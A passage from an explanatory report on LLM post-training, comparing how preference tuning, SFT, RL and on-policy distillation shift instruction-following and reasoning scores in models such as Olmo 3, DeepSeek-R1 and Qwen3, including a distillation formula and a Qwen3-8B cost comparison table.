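Preference tuning lowered IFEval scores in both Olmo 3 and the first Nemotron-Cascade, and RL with checkable constraints then raised them by more than they had fallen. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the stages that included preference rewards raised IFEval scores, but those stages also used other rewards, which in Qwen3 included rules for instruction following. Preference training seems most likely to harm instruction following when it is the only objective.

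Preference tuning can also be the stage that improves reasoning the most. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports AIME 2026 scores of 47 before SFT, 53 after it and 70 after a preference-tuning stage. It doesn't report compliance scores for these stages, so we can't tell whether compliance fell as reasoning improved.

### Why a stage's score is not the method's score

Each stage in these pipelines changes the data and the objective as well as the method. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage raised IFEval by 6.1 points, but it was also the first stage to include large-scale general data. RL on the same prompts might have raised the score as much. To isolate the effect of the method, a developer would have to train two copies of a checkpoint on the same prompts, one with SFT and one with RL. None of the four records includes this comparison.

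How much of a model's progress appears under SFT or RL also depends on whether a teacher's worked reasoning is already available. Nemotron-Cascade and Olmo 3 reached most of their final AIME scores through SFT alone, using such reasoning. DeepSeek-AI had to develop more of it itself, so RL accounts for more of R1's visible progress. Reasoning that one developer obtains through RL can therefore appear as an SFT gain for another developer that trains on it.

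A stage may also help later training in ways that its own score doesn't reflect. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL improved Olmo 3 more when it started from the DPO model than directly from the SFT model, even though DPO had lowered compliance. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that the SFT checkpoint with the better score sometimes led to the worse final model.

Large training runs are expensive, and developers seldom repeat them. Ettinger and colleagues measured test noise by running each test three times on 14 models. The standard deviation was 0.88 points for IFEval and 0.54 for AIME 2024. The difference between two single IFEval results would then have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so the 3.3-point drop after DPO is probably real. But repeating a test doesn't show how much the result would vary if the team trained the model again. Wang and colleagues attribute most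 of the small changes in subjects that a stage didn't target to test noise and their choice of checkpoint.

That choice introduces its own bias, because developers keep the checkpoints and orders that work. They usually describe the ones that failed in a sentence without numbers, as with the reversed order in Nemotron-Cascade. Leading closed developers publish little of this information, so the records may not be typical of the strongest models.

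### On-policy distillation to transfer and merge abilities

A long series of stages tends to weaken some ability along the way. Developers increasingly deal with this through on-policy distillation, the method that Wei and colleagues tried as their last repair. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, the advantage of token $y_t$ in the student's response is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

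If the student gives a token a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −1.39. Distillation thus combines SFT's detailed signal with RL's practice of training a model on its own output.

Alibaba trains its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation instead of the four-stage process. These models are first trained on responses generated by a larger Qwen3 model and finish with on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares that final step with RL on mathematics and code, with both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint.

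| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2024, best@64 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | – |
| RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than RL with a tenth of the computation, but that comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, which had itself gone through RL. RL left best@64 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would expect, while distillation raised it. The increase was only one problem, though there was also an increase of the same size on AIME 2025.

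Distillation can also come in the middle of training. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that also read images and video, it comes between SFT and RL. The distillation data contain only text, but reasoning about images also improved. In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), distillation is also the second of three stages.

Yang and colleagues use distillation partway through their pipeline to merge abilities from different checkpoints of the same model. They noticed that RL with verifiable rewards often shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics, while preference training could weaken compliance. So they used three checkpoints as teachers, one for each ability they wanted to keep, and selected among them according to the prompt. All three came from the same SFT model as the student, so they shared its tokenizer and produced text in a similar style.

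On the harder prompts of ArenaHard v2, the student's score rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps of distillation, while ordinary preference RL from the same starting point reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The 52 steps don't include the RL that researchers had already used to train the preference teacher. In a separate math-only run, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0%, matching the teacher, while GRPO reached 91.0% in a similar number of steps. A one-point gap on 30 problems is too small to rank the two methods.

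Yang and colleagues' choice of teachers almost reverses the slogan "SFT for format, RL for reasoning." For mathematics, they used the checkpoint from the end of SFT, which had been trained on millions of solutions written by larger models. For instruction following and structured output, they used a checkpoint that had been through RL.
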